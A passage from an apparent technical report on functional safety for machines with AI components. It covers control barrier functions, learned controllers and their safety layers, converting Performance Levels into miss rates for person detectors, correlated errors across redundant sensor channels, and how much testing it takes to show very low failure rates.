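For the hall vehicle, h can be the distance to the person minus the field needed at the current speed. The person and the vehicle approach each other at v + 1.6 metres per second. Acceleration also uses up margin, because a faster vehicle needs a longer field. With the figures from the table and γ set to one per second, the inequality at 1.5 metres per second becomes

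u ≤ (h − 3.1) / 3.4

where u is the acceleration. If the person is ten metres away, h is about 5.5 and the vehicle may still accelerate at 0.7 metres per second squared. At 7.6 metres it may no longer accelerate. If it is still doing 1.5 at six metres, it must brake at 0.46 or harder, and at 4.46 metres it must brake at 0.91, which is just within its ability. A Simplex switch would let the vehicle continue at full speed until 4.46 metres and then brake as hard as possible. A larger γ makes the barrier function behave more like the switch.

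*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) measured how much productivity this can gain. The study simulated a robot arm doing pick-and-place work for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), with recorded human movements nearby. With a standard speed limiter, which assumes the person keeps approaching at constant speed, the arm completed 41 laps. With a barrier function that also used the person's measured acceleration, it completed 789 laps and reached 93 per cent of its target points. With a simpler barrier function, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63 per cent of the points, because it swung far off its path to avoid people and even moved into the operator's workspace.

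Parma and colleagues conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but their test with a real arm shows how much that guarantee depends on its assumptions. When a person approached fast, the arm was already braking or starting to move away but could not reverse quickly enough, so h fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards them. A larger minimum distance would reduce the problem but lose some of the productivity gain.

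The layer's own software also needs assessment. In 0.0004 per cent of control cycles, its search program failed to find a permitted command in time, and the robot repeated its previous command. At 500 cycles per second, that is about seven times an hour. One repeat lasts two milliseconds and matters little, but an assessor would want to know whether several could occur in a row.

### The Hitachi project

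Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute for cognitive systems, combined several protective measures around one learned controller in a project for Hitachi from August 2024 to March 2025. Its *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to move a cube to a target without hitting a worker, who entered the workspace in different ways. The arm's motion planner was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. This training does not guarantee that a particular movement is safe.

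The researchers started with a general list of risk factors for AI and analysed how each could affect the robot. They then chose measures that reduce those risks while the robot is running, and grouped them as self-protecting, self-monitoring or self-checking. Together, these form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the planner. The design follows the architecture section of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report on AI and functional safety.

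Fraunhofer IKS ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and recorded how many ended safely and how many ended with the cube at its target. Each safety measure raised the share of safe runs, and using all of them together raised it further, which suggests that they compensate for different weaknesses. The envelope also stopped the robot in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely by itself, a loss of productivity that the institute considers acceptable.

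The project provides evidence that the measures help, but it does not establish a Performance Level. At ten demands an hour, PL d allows about one dangerous failure in ten million demands. Simulating 10,000 scenarios can show which measures work best, but that sample is far too small to confirm such a low rate, and the simulated worker may not behave like a real one. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) also note in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* that research on such architectures for learned controllers is still sparse.

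### A limit on how often the layer has to act

AI can respect every limit on speed and space and still exceed the assessed demand rate. Suppose a guard has a PFD of 10⁻³, and the risk assessment assumes it has to act once a year. The expected number of hazardous events is 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. If the AI learns a strategy that triggers the guard every week, the number rises to 52 × 0.001 = 0.052 a year, or one in about 19 years. The guard is also no longer in low-demand operation, so the manufacturer has to establish a PFH instead of relying on the PFD.

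The 0.052 figure applies directly to a guard that fails independently on one demand in a thousand, such as a sensor that occasionally misses an object. A mechanical guard, like the packaging robot's weight limiter, is more likely to break and stay broken. The limiter breaks once in 500 years and is tested annually, so with weekly demands each breakdown leads to about 26 hazardous events in a row, and the average is again 0.052 events a year. If someone repairs the guard after the first event, the average falls to about 0.002, twice the assessed figure. A manufacturer therefore has to know how a guard fails before estimating how much harm a higher demand rate would do.

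Training with the safety layer active can make frequent demands on it more likely, because the layer corrects the model's mistakes and the model may never learn to avoid them. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 models, some with a safety layer and some without, and tested them with the layer on and off. One task was to dock a simulated spacecraft in two dimensions without exceeding a speed limit that tightened near the target. In one group trained with a layer, the models succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts with the layer on and 34 per cent with it off, and their average score fell from 2 to −22. The penalty for a crash was only one point, so most of the fall must have come from penalties for speeding.

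The models' dependence on the safety layer varied with the task and the training run. Models trained to balance a pendulum did equally well without the layer, while results in the docking task differed between training runs that started from different random numbers. A small penalty for each intervention during training made dependence less likely. In the two-dimensional task, it narrowed the gap to 73 per cent with the layer and 46 per cent without. In a three-dimensional version, the penalised models did equally well with and without the layer. Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a layer and penalising unsafe behaviour directly, which is practical in simulation but not around real people.

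*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the safety layer intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps in one version of a pendulum experiment, so a conventional controller did most of the balancing. A developer who checked only whether the pendulum stayed up would not have noticed this.

These results qualify the claim that engineers can change the AI without repeating the verification. They may not need to recheck the layer's logic, but they do need to check how often the new version triggers it. A simple counter in the safety controller could enforce the assessed demand rate, for instance by returning the machine to a fixed, programmed strategy when demands exceed that rate.

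### Layers that rely on learned perception

A safety layer can respond only to what its sensors detect. A laser scanner needs no trained model to measure distances, so conventional methods can assess it. But it cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, and in a crowded hall a five-metre field would make the vehicle stop for almost everything. A manufacturer might therefore use the camera model to select which objects the scanner ignores. If the model misclassified a crouching worker as a pallet, the scanner would ignore the worker. Using the model this way would make it part of the safety function again, and all three conditions would apply to it.

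Some developers build the safety layer itself from AI. *PROTECT*, a joint project of Fraunhofer IKS and another Fraunhofer institute, has a prototype safety layer that detects people with cameras and a trained model. The aim is to outperform light barriers and make the whole system more efficient. This may well be useful, but the layer then needs the kind of evidence about AI that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

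Fraunhofer has also developed a system that projects safety lines around a robot and uses cameras to recognise people, including their fingers. The entire system switches off if the cameras or projectors stop working. This protects people when a camera fails, but the software can still overlook a hand when the camera is working perfectly. Engineers call this a performance shortfall. A check for broken hardware cannot detect it, but checks for unfamiliar inputs can catch some cases.

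A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, since copies of one learned detector tend to share its faults. The paper extends the Simplex architecture to perception and lets the learned and safety-related parts cooperate. This can make the system less restrictive, but any exchange of information could also carry an error from the learned part into the safety layer, and an assessor would have to rule that out.

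### Unsafe stops and needless stops

Stopping is the obvious backup for most machines, but it is sometimes dangerous. A vehicle that has pinned someone against a rack keeps them trapped if it stops. A truck carrying a high load may drop it under hard braking. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the F-16 system has to perform a recovery manoeuvre.

Such manoeuvres are harder to verify than a stop, because the machine moves into space that may contain another person or a wall. Parma and colleagues warn that a robot dodging people can hit fixed equipment or confuse the operator. Their better controller limits how far the arm may leave its path and brakes as hard as possible when it finds no permitted command. A manufacturer who needs a backup other than stopping has to assess the manoeuvre separately for each situation in which the machine might use it.

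Needless stops are also dangerous because they give people a reason to disable the layer. The simulated arm completed 41 laps with the standard limiter and 789 in the same time with the barrier function. If a real plant lost that much output, somebody would probably look for a way around the limiter. IFA found that operators adjust saw guards incorrectly, and manufacturers have to allow for such foreseeable misuse. If staff bypassed the hall vehicle's layer for one per cent of its operating time, at ten demands an hour, the vehicle would have an unprotected encounter every ten hours on average, which is 100,000 times the rate of dangerous failures that PL d allows.

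The size of the protective field strongly affects the number of needless stops. A large field lets the machine move fast, but it also detects people who are passing by without going near the machine. Shrinking the field reduces these stops but requires the machine to move more slowly or brake harder. To find a better compromise, Bajrami and colleagues used a camera and a trained model to record where people walked at two working robot cells over several shifts. They proposed reducing the protective distance in one cell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9 per cent on average across the two cells.

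The trained model in this project has no safety function. It only makes recommendations, which a safety engineer reviews, so a mistake can lead to a poor recommendation but cannot switch off the protection. Even so, Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any company beyond the two partners. Companies worried about data protection, and the two partners were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues recommend choosing the field before the cell enters service, although reliable data on where people walk are available only once it is running.

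## Turning a required reliability level into a target for a trained model

When a trained model alone decides whether anyone is in the vehicle's way, the second condition of 2021 applies directly to the model. The risk assessment limits dangerous failures per hour, but developers usually measure the share of images that a model gets wrong. Converting between the two starts with simple arithmetic, but the later steps depend on which errors matter and whether they occur together.

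### From failures per hour to misses per demand

Dividing the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour by the hall vehicle's ten demands an hour gives

10⁻⁶ / 10 = 10⁻⁷

or one missed person in ten million demands. This is still too generous, because it leaves no allowance for failures of the cameras, computer and brakes. If that hardware uses up half the limit, the model may miss only one person in twenty million. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recommends such a split, on the grounds that AI has a failure probability and should therefore receive part of the budget for dangerous failures.

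The same arithmetic appears in machinery standards. In TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people, IEC (2019), the standards body for electrical technology, covers sensors for which no sufficient product standard exists. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, apply it to trained models with the formula

P > 1 − L/D

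where P is the probability that the output is safe, L the upper limit on PFH and D the number of demands per hour. The specification also has six performance classes, A to F. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, class E corresponds to SIL 3 and allows a failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Since SIL 3 allows up to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, that figure fits a machine with four demands an hour. Class D allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which fits SIL 2 at the same demand rate but is too lenient for the hall vehicle with its ten demands.

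PFD is already a probability per demand, but its bands assume at most one demand a year, which makes them too lenient for a hall vehicle. The strictest value in the SIL 2 band is one failure in 1,000 demands. A hall vehicle that missed one person in 1,000 would have a dangerous failure every 100 hours, ten thousand times as often as PL d allows.

The conversion also makes PFH depend on where the model is used. A model that misses a fixed share of people fails dangerously more often as traffic increases, unlike a brake that breaks and stays broken. At fifty demands an hour, a miss rate of 10⁻⁷ results in 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is only PL b. A manufacturer therefore cannot give a PFH for a model without assuming a demand rate.

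For models that estimate a distance instead of answering yes or no, Morikawa and Matsubara define a tolerable error and require the estimate to stay within it with probability P. Suppose the vehicle's estimates follow a normal distribution around the true distance, with a standard deviation of ten centimetres. Only overestimates are dangerous. One estimate in ten million is more than 5.2 standard deviations too high, so the protective field needs an extra 52 centimetres. However, a model's largest errors may be far more common than under a normal distribution. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) conservatively counts such outliers as failures, along with objects that the system misses.

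### Why accuracy per image is the wrong measure

A person who walks towards the vehicle appears in several images, and one timely detection can be enough to trigger the brakes. Suppose the cameras can recognise people from five metres away and take ten images a second. When travelling at one metre per second, the vehicle needs a field of 2.88 metres. If the vehicle and the person approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, the cameras have 0.8 seconds, or eight images, before the distance is less than 2.88 metres.

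If errors in those eight images were independent, the model could miss the person in 13 per cent of images and still meet the target, because 0.13⁸ is about 8 × 10⁻⁸. If the model always got either all eight right or all eight wrong, it would need an error rate of 10⁻⁷ per image, which is more than a million times lower.

The second assumption is closer to reality, because the person wears the same coat in all eight images and appears in nearly the same pose and light. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that a car's images are highly correlated until it has driven about a metre and have little correlation after ten metres. The hall vehicle covers only 80 centimetres in eight images, so by this rule of thumb the eight images provide little more evidence than one.

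An example from Fraunhofer IKS shows how much depends on this assumption. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a detector they developed to stop a robot arm when people approach, but not when driverless vehicles do. The target was PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The model missed 1,897 (about 25 per cent) of the 7,532 people marked in the test images. Many were difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or whose clothing covered them fully. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that nine consecutive images would be enough to meet the target, because 0.2518⁹ is less than 10⁻⁵.

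They add that this holds only if the errors are independent, but their own examples suggest otherwise. The model had trouble with a person bending to tie a shoe and another carrying a box that hid most of the body. Both situations can easily last longer than nine images. The calculation also compares a probability per demand with a limit per hour. At ten demands an hour, PL b allows a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ per demand, which would take eleven images even if the errors were independent.

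*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a more complete derivation for an aviation camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The aircraft may be moving at 30 knots, the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. This leaves time for twelve images. The software confirms a sign if the model finds it in at least six of them.

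If errors are independent and the model misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, the probability of seven or more misses in twelve images is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well within the target. The highest tolerable miss rate is about 12.4 per cent. Pai therefore requires the model to find the sign in at least 90 per cent of images.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the requirement is still conservative because random errors are worse than perfect behaviour and better than consistent failure. This argument does not cover errors that cluster. A model could recognise nine signs out of ten in every image of them, and miss the tenth in every image because it is weathered. It would miss 10 per cent of images, as permitted, but also 10 per cent of signs, which is 500 times the target. Pai has a separate requirement for whole taxi operations and wants developers to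 test it with realistic, correlated sequences, which would reveal the problem. The per-image figure is a useful guide during development, but it cannot replace a test of complete events.

Averages over images also mix harmless errors with dangerous ones. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) considers whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 images has failed, and counts only errors that could lead to a safety incident as failures. If the hall vehicle misses someone 20 metres away, it has plenty of time to correct the mistake. If it mistakes a pallet for a person, it stops needlessly and loses time but does not hit anyone.

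Engineers can find out which errors matter by working backwards from the accident. *The missing link* (2021) starts with a hazard, identifies the patterns of missed detections that could cause it, and measures only how often those patterns occur. For the hall vehicle, such a pattern might be failing to detect a person three to five metres away eight times in a row. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) applies similar reasoning to aircraft collision avoidance, where a camera's chance of detecting another aircraft falls with distance because the aircraft takes up fewer pixels. The study varied the camera's field of view and detection probability, and simulated how often aircraft came dangerously close to each other.

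Even a correct detection is useless if it comes after the deadline. If someone steps out from behind a rack three metres away, the vehicle has 0.05 seconds before the distance becomes too short to stop, which is less than the interval between two images. A rule that waits for several detections would always be too late, and a better model would not help, so the manufacturer has to reduce the speed near racks or keep people from stepping out there.

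### Is a missed person a dangerous failure?

The calculation so far counts every dangerous miss as a dangerous failure. This is disputed, because engineers devised PFH for control systems that break down, whereas missing a person is usually a performance shortfall. A model that overlooks a crouching worker may correctly detect the next person a minute later.

The car industry covers the two problems in separate standards, ISO 26262 for hazards from malfunctions and ISO 21448 for hazards from functions that are not good enough for their task. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to classify problems with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Damaged hardware, poor calibration and software errors are faults under ISO 26262, while fog or glare that corrupts the data falls under ISO 21448.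 The two kinds of problem can also combine, as when a scratch on a lens does no harm until the sun is low.

Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. They then improve the system or restrict its use, and set a target for the remaining risk. This approach suits trained models because developers examine specific cases, such as the person tying a shoe, as well as average performance. But the standard has no scale comparable to PL or SIL, and it was not written to determine whether the remaining misses are compatible with PL d, which a machine manufacturer still needs to know.

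TS 62998-1, which IEC is turning into a full standard, comes closer to an answer. Slovenia's standards institute lists the draft as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026). The draft limits how often environmental interference may stop a sensor from detecting people, and links its performance classes to PL and SIL. It also sets minimum probabilities for the sensor's decisions. Failing to detect a person in fog therefore counts towards a numerical limit, even though no component is defective.

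The draft defines a "failure to danger" as one that makes the sensor unable to perform its safety function within the stated response time, so a late detection also counts. It defines a "loss of detection capability" as occurring only within the limits of use that the manufacturer has specified. If the manufacturer excludes dense fog, a miss in dense fog does not count against the sensor. The machine must then stay out of dense fog, so meeting the reliability target depends on staying within the assessed limits.

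Researchers disagree about whether such numbers make sense for trained models. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) proposed not applying the required level directly to a field robot's vision algorithms, because functional safety concerns whether a system is working, not how well it performs. Developers would then only have to check that the cameras and algorithms were functioning, and a detector could pass that check while missing a quarter of the people in front of it.

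Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects the numerical approach for a different reason. Hardware techniques assume random failures at known rates, whereas software and trained models fail systematically. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and warns that trying to do so will not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. The conventional standards support part of this objection, since they also assign no failure rate to software.

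Pai's reply is that the model may be deterministic but its inputs are not. The probability of failure is

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum covers every possible input x. Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. Pai acknowledges that including the model's error probability in a fault tree departs from aviation practice, which calculates failure probabilities only for hardware.

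The formula is sound, but its result applies to a model in a particular place. Suppose a detector never recognises people in fire-protection suits but makes no other mistakes. It meets the target in a hall where people in such suits account for fewer than one demand in ten million. In another hall, the works fire brigade trains once a week, and each time one person in a suit steps in front of the vehicle. The detector therefore misses one of the week's 1,680 demands, a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is thousands of times too high.

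Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest against a failure rate used alone. Engineers cannot learn about the suits from the rate, and it becomes invalid when the operational profile changes. But without a rate, nobody can decide whether the known weaknesses are rare enough to accept. A manufacturer needs both the search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448 and a numerical limit like those in TS 62998-1. The case for a numerical limit is also stronger for a trained model than for conventional software, because developers try to remove every fault they find in a program but release a trained model knowing that some errors remain.

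### Sharing the target between channels

One miss in ten million is a very demanding target for a single camera model. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) concluded from the reports published by then that neither neural networks nor conventional image processing would miss fewer than 2 per cent of obstacles. One remedy is to use two channels and stop the machine if either detects a person. A dangerous miss then occurs only if both channels fail on the same demand.

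If each channel misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million demands. Usually, though, some misses have a common cause, such as a dirty windscreen in front of both cameras. Engineers often describe this with a factor β, the share of a channel's misses that the other channel also makes for the same reason. For a miss rate p, the probability that both miss is approximately

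βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 10⁻³ and β at 5 per cent, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second only 9 × 10⁻⁷, so the second channel reduces misses by a factor of about 20 instead of 1,000. The table shows the result for the hall vehicle. Its third row uses a correlation of 0.60 between the two channels' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both always miss the same people.

| Relationship between two channels that each miss 1 in 1,000 | Probability that both miss | Dangerous misses per hour | Multiple of the PL d limit |
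|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 5 per cent of misses in common | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 510 |
| Correlation of 0.60 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻³ | 6,000 |
| Identical misses | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻² | 10,000 |

Two independent channels could each miss about one person in 3,000 and together miss only one in ten million. If 5 per cent of each channel's misses were shared by both, meeting the same target would allow each only one miss in 500,000. Reducing the overlap can therefore help far more than improving either channel. Using two channels also causes more needless stops, because each raises its own false alarms and the vehicle stops for nearly all of them.

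Gleirscher and colleagues apply this idea to driverless freight trains. They set a limit of 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour and assume that an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice a day. Each detection module combines a neural network with conventional image processing. If the two methods each miss 4 per cent of obstacles, independently of each other, the module misses 0.16 per cent, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ obstacles per hour, which is more than a thousand times the limit. The design therefore uses three differently developed modules and brakes the train whenever they disagree. If the modules also fail independently, the rate falls to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 1/300 of the limit.

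This result depends almost entirely on the modules' misses being independent. If 5 per cent of a module's misses were common to all three, the rate would be about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly 70 times the limit. All the channels use cameras, so fog or snow could affect them together. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect such conditions and stop the train.

For the remaining errors, they propose a statistical test. An algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's decision, and the test checks whether the two sets of pixels are independent. If they are not, developers retrain the network with other data or change its structure. But two channels can rely on different parts of an image and still both overlook a dark object on dark ballast. Directly comparing the obstacles each channel misses would be more convincing.

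Railway rules don't yet allow the underlying argument. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the European standard EN 50129 allows redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults. They therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets developers include a trained model's remaining errors in their calculations.

Morikawa and Matsubara also propose redundancy for safety functions, with at least three models. They suggest giving each channel a different type of model, different training data and a different development team. They roughly compared five safety concepts by cost and difficulty, and rated redundancy the most demanding.

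### How often different models make the same mistakes

Doubts about whether separately developed programs fail independently are older than modern machine learning. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. Most programs failed very rarely, but in 1,255 cases at least two failed together, far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Separate teams had made related mistakes, partly because some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone.

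Two channels can miss the same people because the same conditions are difficult for both. Suppose each detects everyone in clear air, but dust fills the hall 1 per cent of the time and each then misses 10 per cent of people. On average, each misses one person in 1,000. Even if their errors in the dust are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of demands, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying their average miss rates.

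Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks fail more independently than the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students. They trained networks to classify handwritten characters and small photographs, and gave them increasingly different training data, structures and starting values. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. If two channels of the hall vehicle had the same correlation, the second would detect only about 40 per cent of the people the first missed.

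A special training method reduced the average correlation to zero but also made the individual networks less accurate. These were preliminary experiments on simple academic tasks, so the figure of 0.60 does not transfer directly to a good person detector, whose rare errors may overlap either more or less than that. But the experiments show that a manufacturer cannot assume that channels fail independently just because different teams trained them.

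Other experiments help explain the overlap. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen image-recognition networks with human observers. In all three experiments, the networks' errors were more alike than the people's were. The networks had all learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) then varied the data and the network structure separately. Two different networks trained on the same pictures generally made more similar errors than two copies of one network trained on very different pictures. A likely reason is that any sufficiently flexible network picks up the same misleading shortcuts from the same data.

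For the hall vehicle, this suggests that training the two channels on separate picture collections helps more than using two kinds of network. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) broadly supports this, finding that errors became less correlated as training methods and data diverged. But both channels may still miss people in fire-protection suits if neither collection includes them.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often gave the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more. If image models behave similarly, improving both channels may lower the miss rate but raise β. Developers would have to measure the overlap again after each update.

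### Combining cameras, lidar and radar

Different types of sensor are more likely to be independent because they respond to different physical properties. A camera has trouble with glare and darkness. Lidar supplies its own light but loses signal in fog, rain and on surfaces that absorb the laser. According to Possenti and colleagues, radar is largely immune to poor light and copes well with bad weather, but reflections can make it detect objects that are not there. Fog is therefore a common cause of failure for a camera and a lidar, but much less so for a camera and a radar.

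How engineers combine the sensors also matters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* criticises the usual practice of merging all the data into one picture of the surroundings, because the sensors then no longer form independent subsystems. It suggests building one subsystem that can operate safely with cameras alone and another that can do so with radar and lidar. If each fails with probability p, both fail together with probability p², but only if nothing, such as heavy rain or a very small person, makes detection harder for both.

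Many sensors cannot fully replace each other. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research by Cassel and colleagues on "incomplete" redundancy, in which each sensor preserves only part of the necessary information. On the hall vehicle, a radar is a full backup for the camera only if the vehicle stops for everything the radar detects. If the camera's classifications determine which objects the vehicle ignores, the radar, like the laser scanner, adds no protection against classification errors.

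Kurzidem and colleagues' approach has a similar limit. They supplement their trained detector with conventional software that detects movement, so that the robot still stops for a worker in an unusual pose that the detector may miss. This should work for someone tying a shoe, but both methods may fail at once if a worker has collapsed in an unusual pose and isn't moving.

Experiments offer only limited evidence on how much different sensors help. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated sensors by giving networks up to five flat views of the same three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more than different training did, but the networks still fell well short of what independent channels would achieve. The views came from one clean digital object, so they could not reproduce fog, reflections or dirt. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds 94 types of fault to recorded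 camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. Developers can use it to find which combinations make their system fail, but it does not measure how often those combinations occur in practice.

IEC's draft cautiously sets a maximum performance class for a system that combines two sensors, and covers verification and validation of the combined system. For the hall vehicle, the safest basis for a claim would be a record of how often both channels miss the same person under real operating conditions. This avoids assuming that the channels fail independently, but the test then has to be large enough to show a rate of one joint miss in ten million demands, instead of one miss in about 3,000 for each channel.

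## Showing reliability by testing

A manufacturer who wants to show that the hall vehicle misses no more than one person in ten million has to observe a very large number of demands. If the model misses each person with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of n demands without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The test must be long enough that a model with a miss rate of p would probably fail it. For a confidence level C, the probability of passing must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

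n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 per cent confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Showing a miss rate no higher than 10⁻⁷ per demand therefore takes about 3 × 10⁷ independent demands without a miss, or three million vehicle-hours at ten demands an hour. The table gives the figures for several Performance Levels, assuming the whole limit is allotted to the model.

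| Target | Misses per demand | Demands without a miss | Vehicle-hours | Time for 100 vehicles running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL b | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 300,000 | 4 months |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 1 million | 14 months |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 30 million | 34 years |

If the cameras, computer and brakes use up half the PL d limit, the model must be tested on 60 million demands. With two independent channels, each is allowed to miss one person in 3,000 and must be tested on only about 9,000 demands, or 900 vehicle-hours.

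A vehicle exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. This does not mean that a vehicle that passes is safe enough with a probability of 95 per cent. A vehicle can also fail even if its model is ten times better than required. Such a model misses one person in 100 million, which gives it a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss in 30 million demands. To pass with 95 per cent probability, it would have to miss only about one person in 600 million.

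### When the model misses someone

A single miss weakens the evidence but does not necessarily mean that the model is too unreliable. After one miss in 30 million demands, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95 per cent confidence rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The required number of demands rises from 3/p to 4.74/p, so the test for PL d grows to 47 million demands, or to 63 million with two misses.

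The manufacturer should decide before the test how many misses to allow. If it plans for none, sees one and then adds 17 million demands, the vehicle gets a second chance to pass. A vehicle exactly at the limit would then pass with a probability of 7.6 per cent instead of 5. Allowing one miss in 47 million demands from the start keeps this probability at 5 per cent. It also makes good designs more likely to pass, and the model that is ten times better than required does so with a probability of 92 per cent.

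These figures apply only if the model stays the same. If developers retrain it after a miss, the count goes back to zero, because the new version may miss people whom the old one detected.

### The limits described in 1993

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot show very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails, so a tester would wait on average more than a million years for the first failure with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

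Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could shorten the test by repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so the faults that remain are rare and removing one helps little. According to the paper, if a system has run for a time t without failure and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, it has an even chance of running for another t without failure. Such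 an assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first see the system run for a billion hours without failure.

Neither argument rules out a test for PL d, whose limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour is a thousand times less strict than the aviation target of 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli call rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour "moderate reliability" and apply their conclusion only to lower rates, which include PL e. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and object to readers who had taken it to set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The reliability that testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends probabilistic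 testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

The hall vehicle also has an advantage over a flight computer, because its demands are short and far apart. Butler and Finelli show that such systems are easier to test if a computer can process recorded inputs much faster than they occur. Thirty million demands of eight images each make 240 million images, which a computer could process in about 28 days at 100 images a second. Making the recordings is harder, since someone has to film 30 million independent encounters and establish that a person was there each time.

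A manufacturer can collect the required test hours by running the model in shadow mode, in which the vehicle records the model's decisions but a conventional laser scanner does the braking, so a miss by the model harms nobody. But a hundred vehicles would still take 3.4 years, during which the manufacturer could not improve the model without restarting the test.

### Using evidence from before the test

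Bayesian inference includes what the manufacturer knew before the test, which the formula 3/p leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates these probabilities with the test results. But a test without failures provides little evidence about very low rates, so the result depends heavily on a prior that nobody can fully justify.

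Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use three: a goal ε that is stricter than the limit p, the assessor's confidence θ that the developers have reached this goal, and a lowest plausible failure rate. Many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim and reports the result for it. If the test produces no failures, this worst case puts every good system exactly at the goal and every bad one just above the limit. The confidence that the failure rate is at most p is then at least

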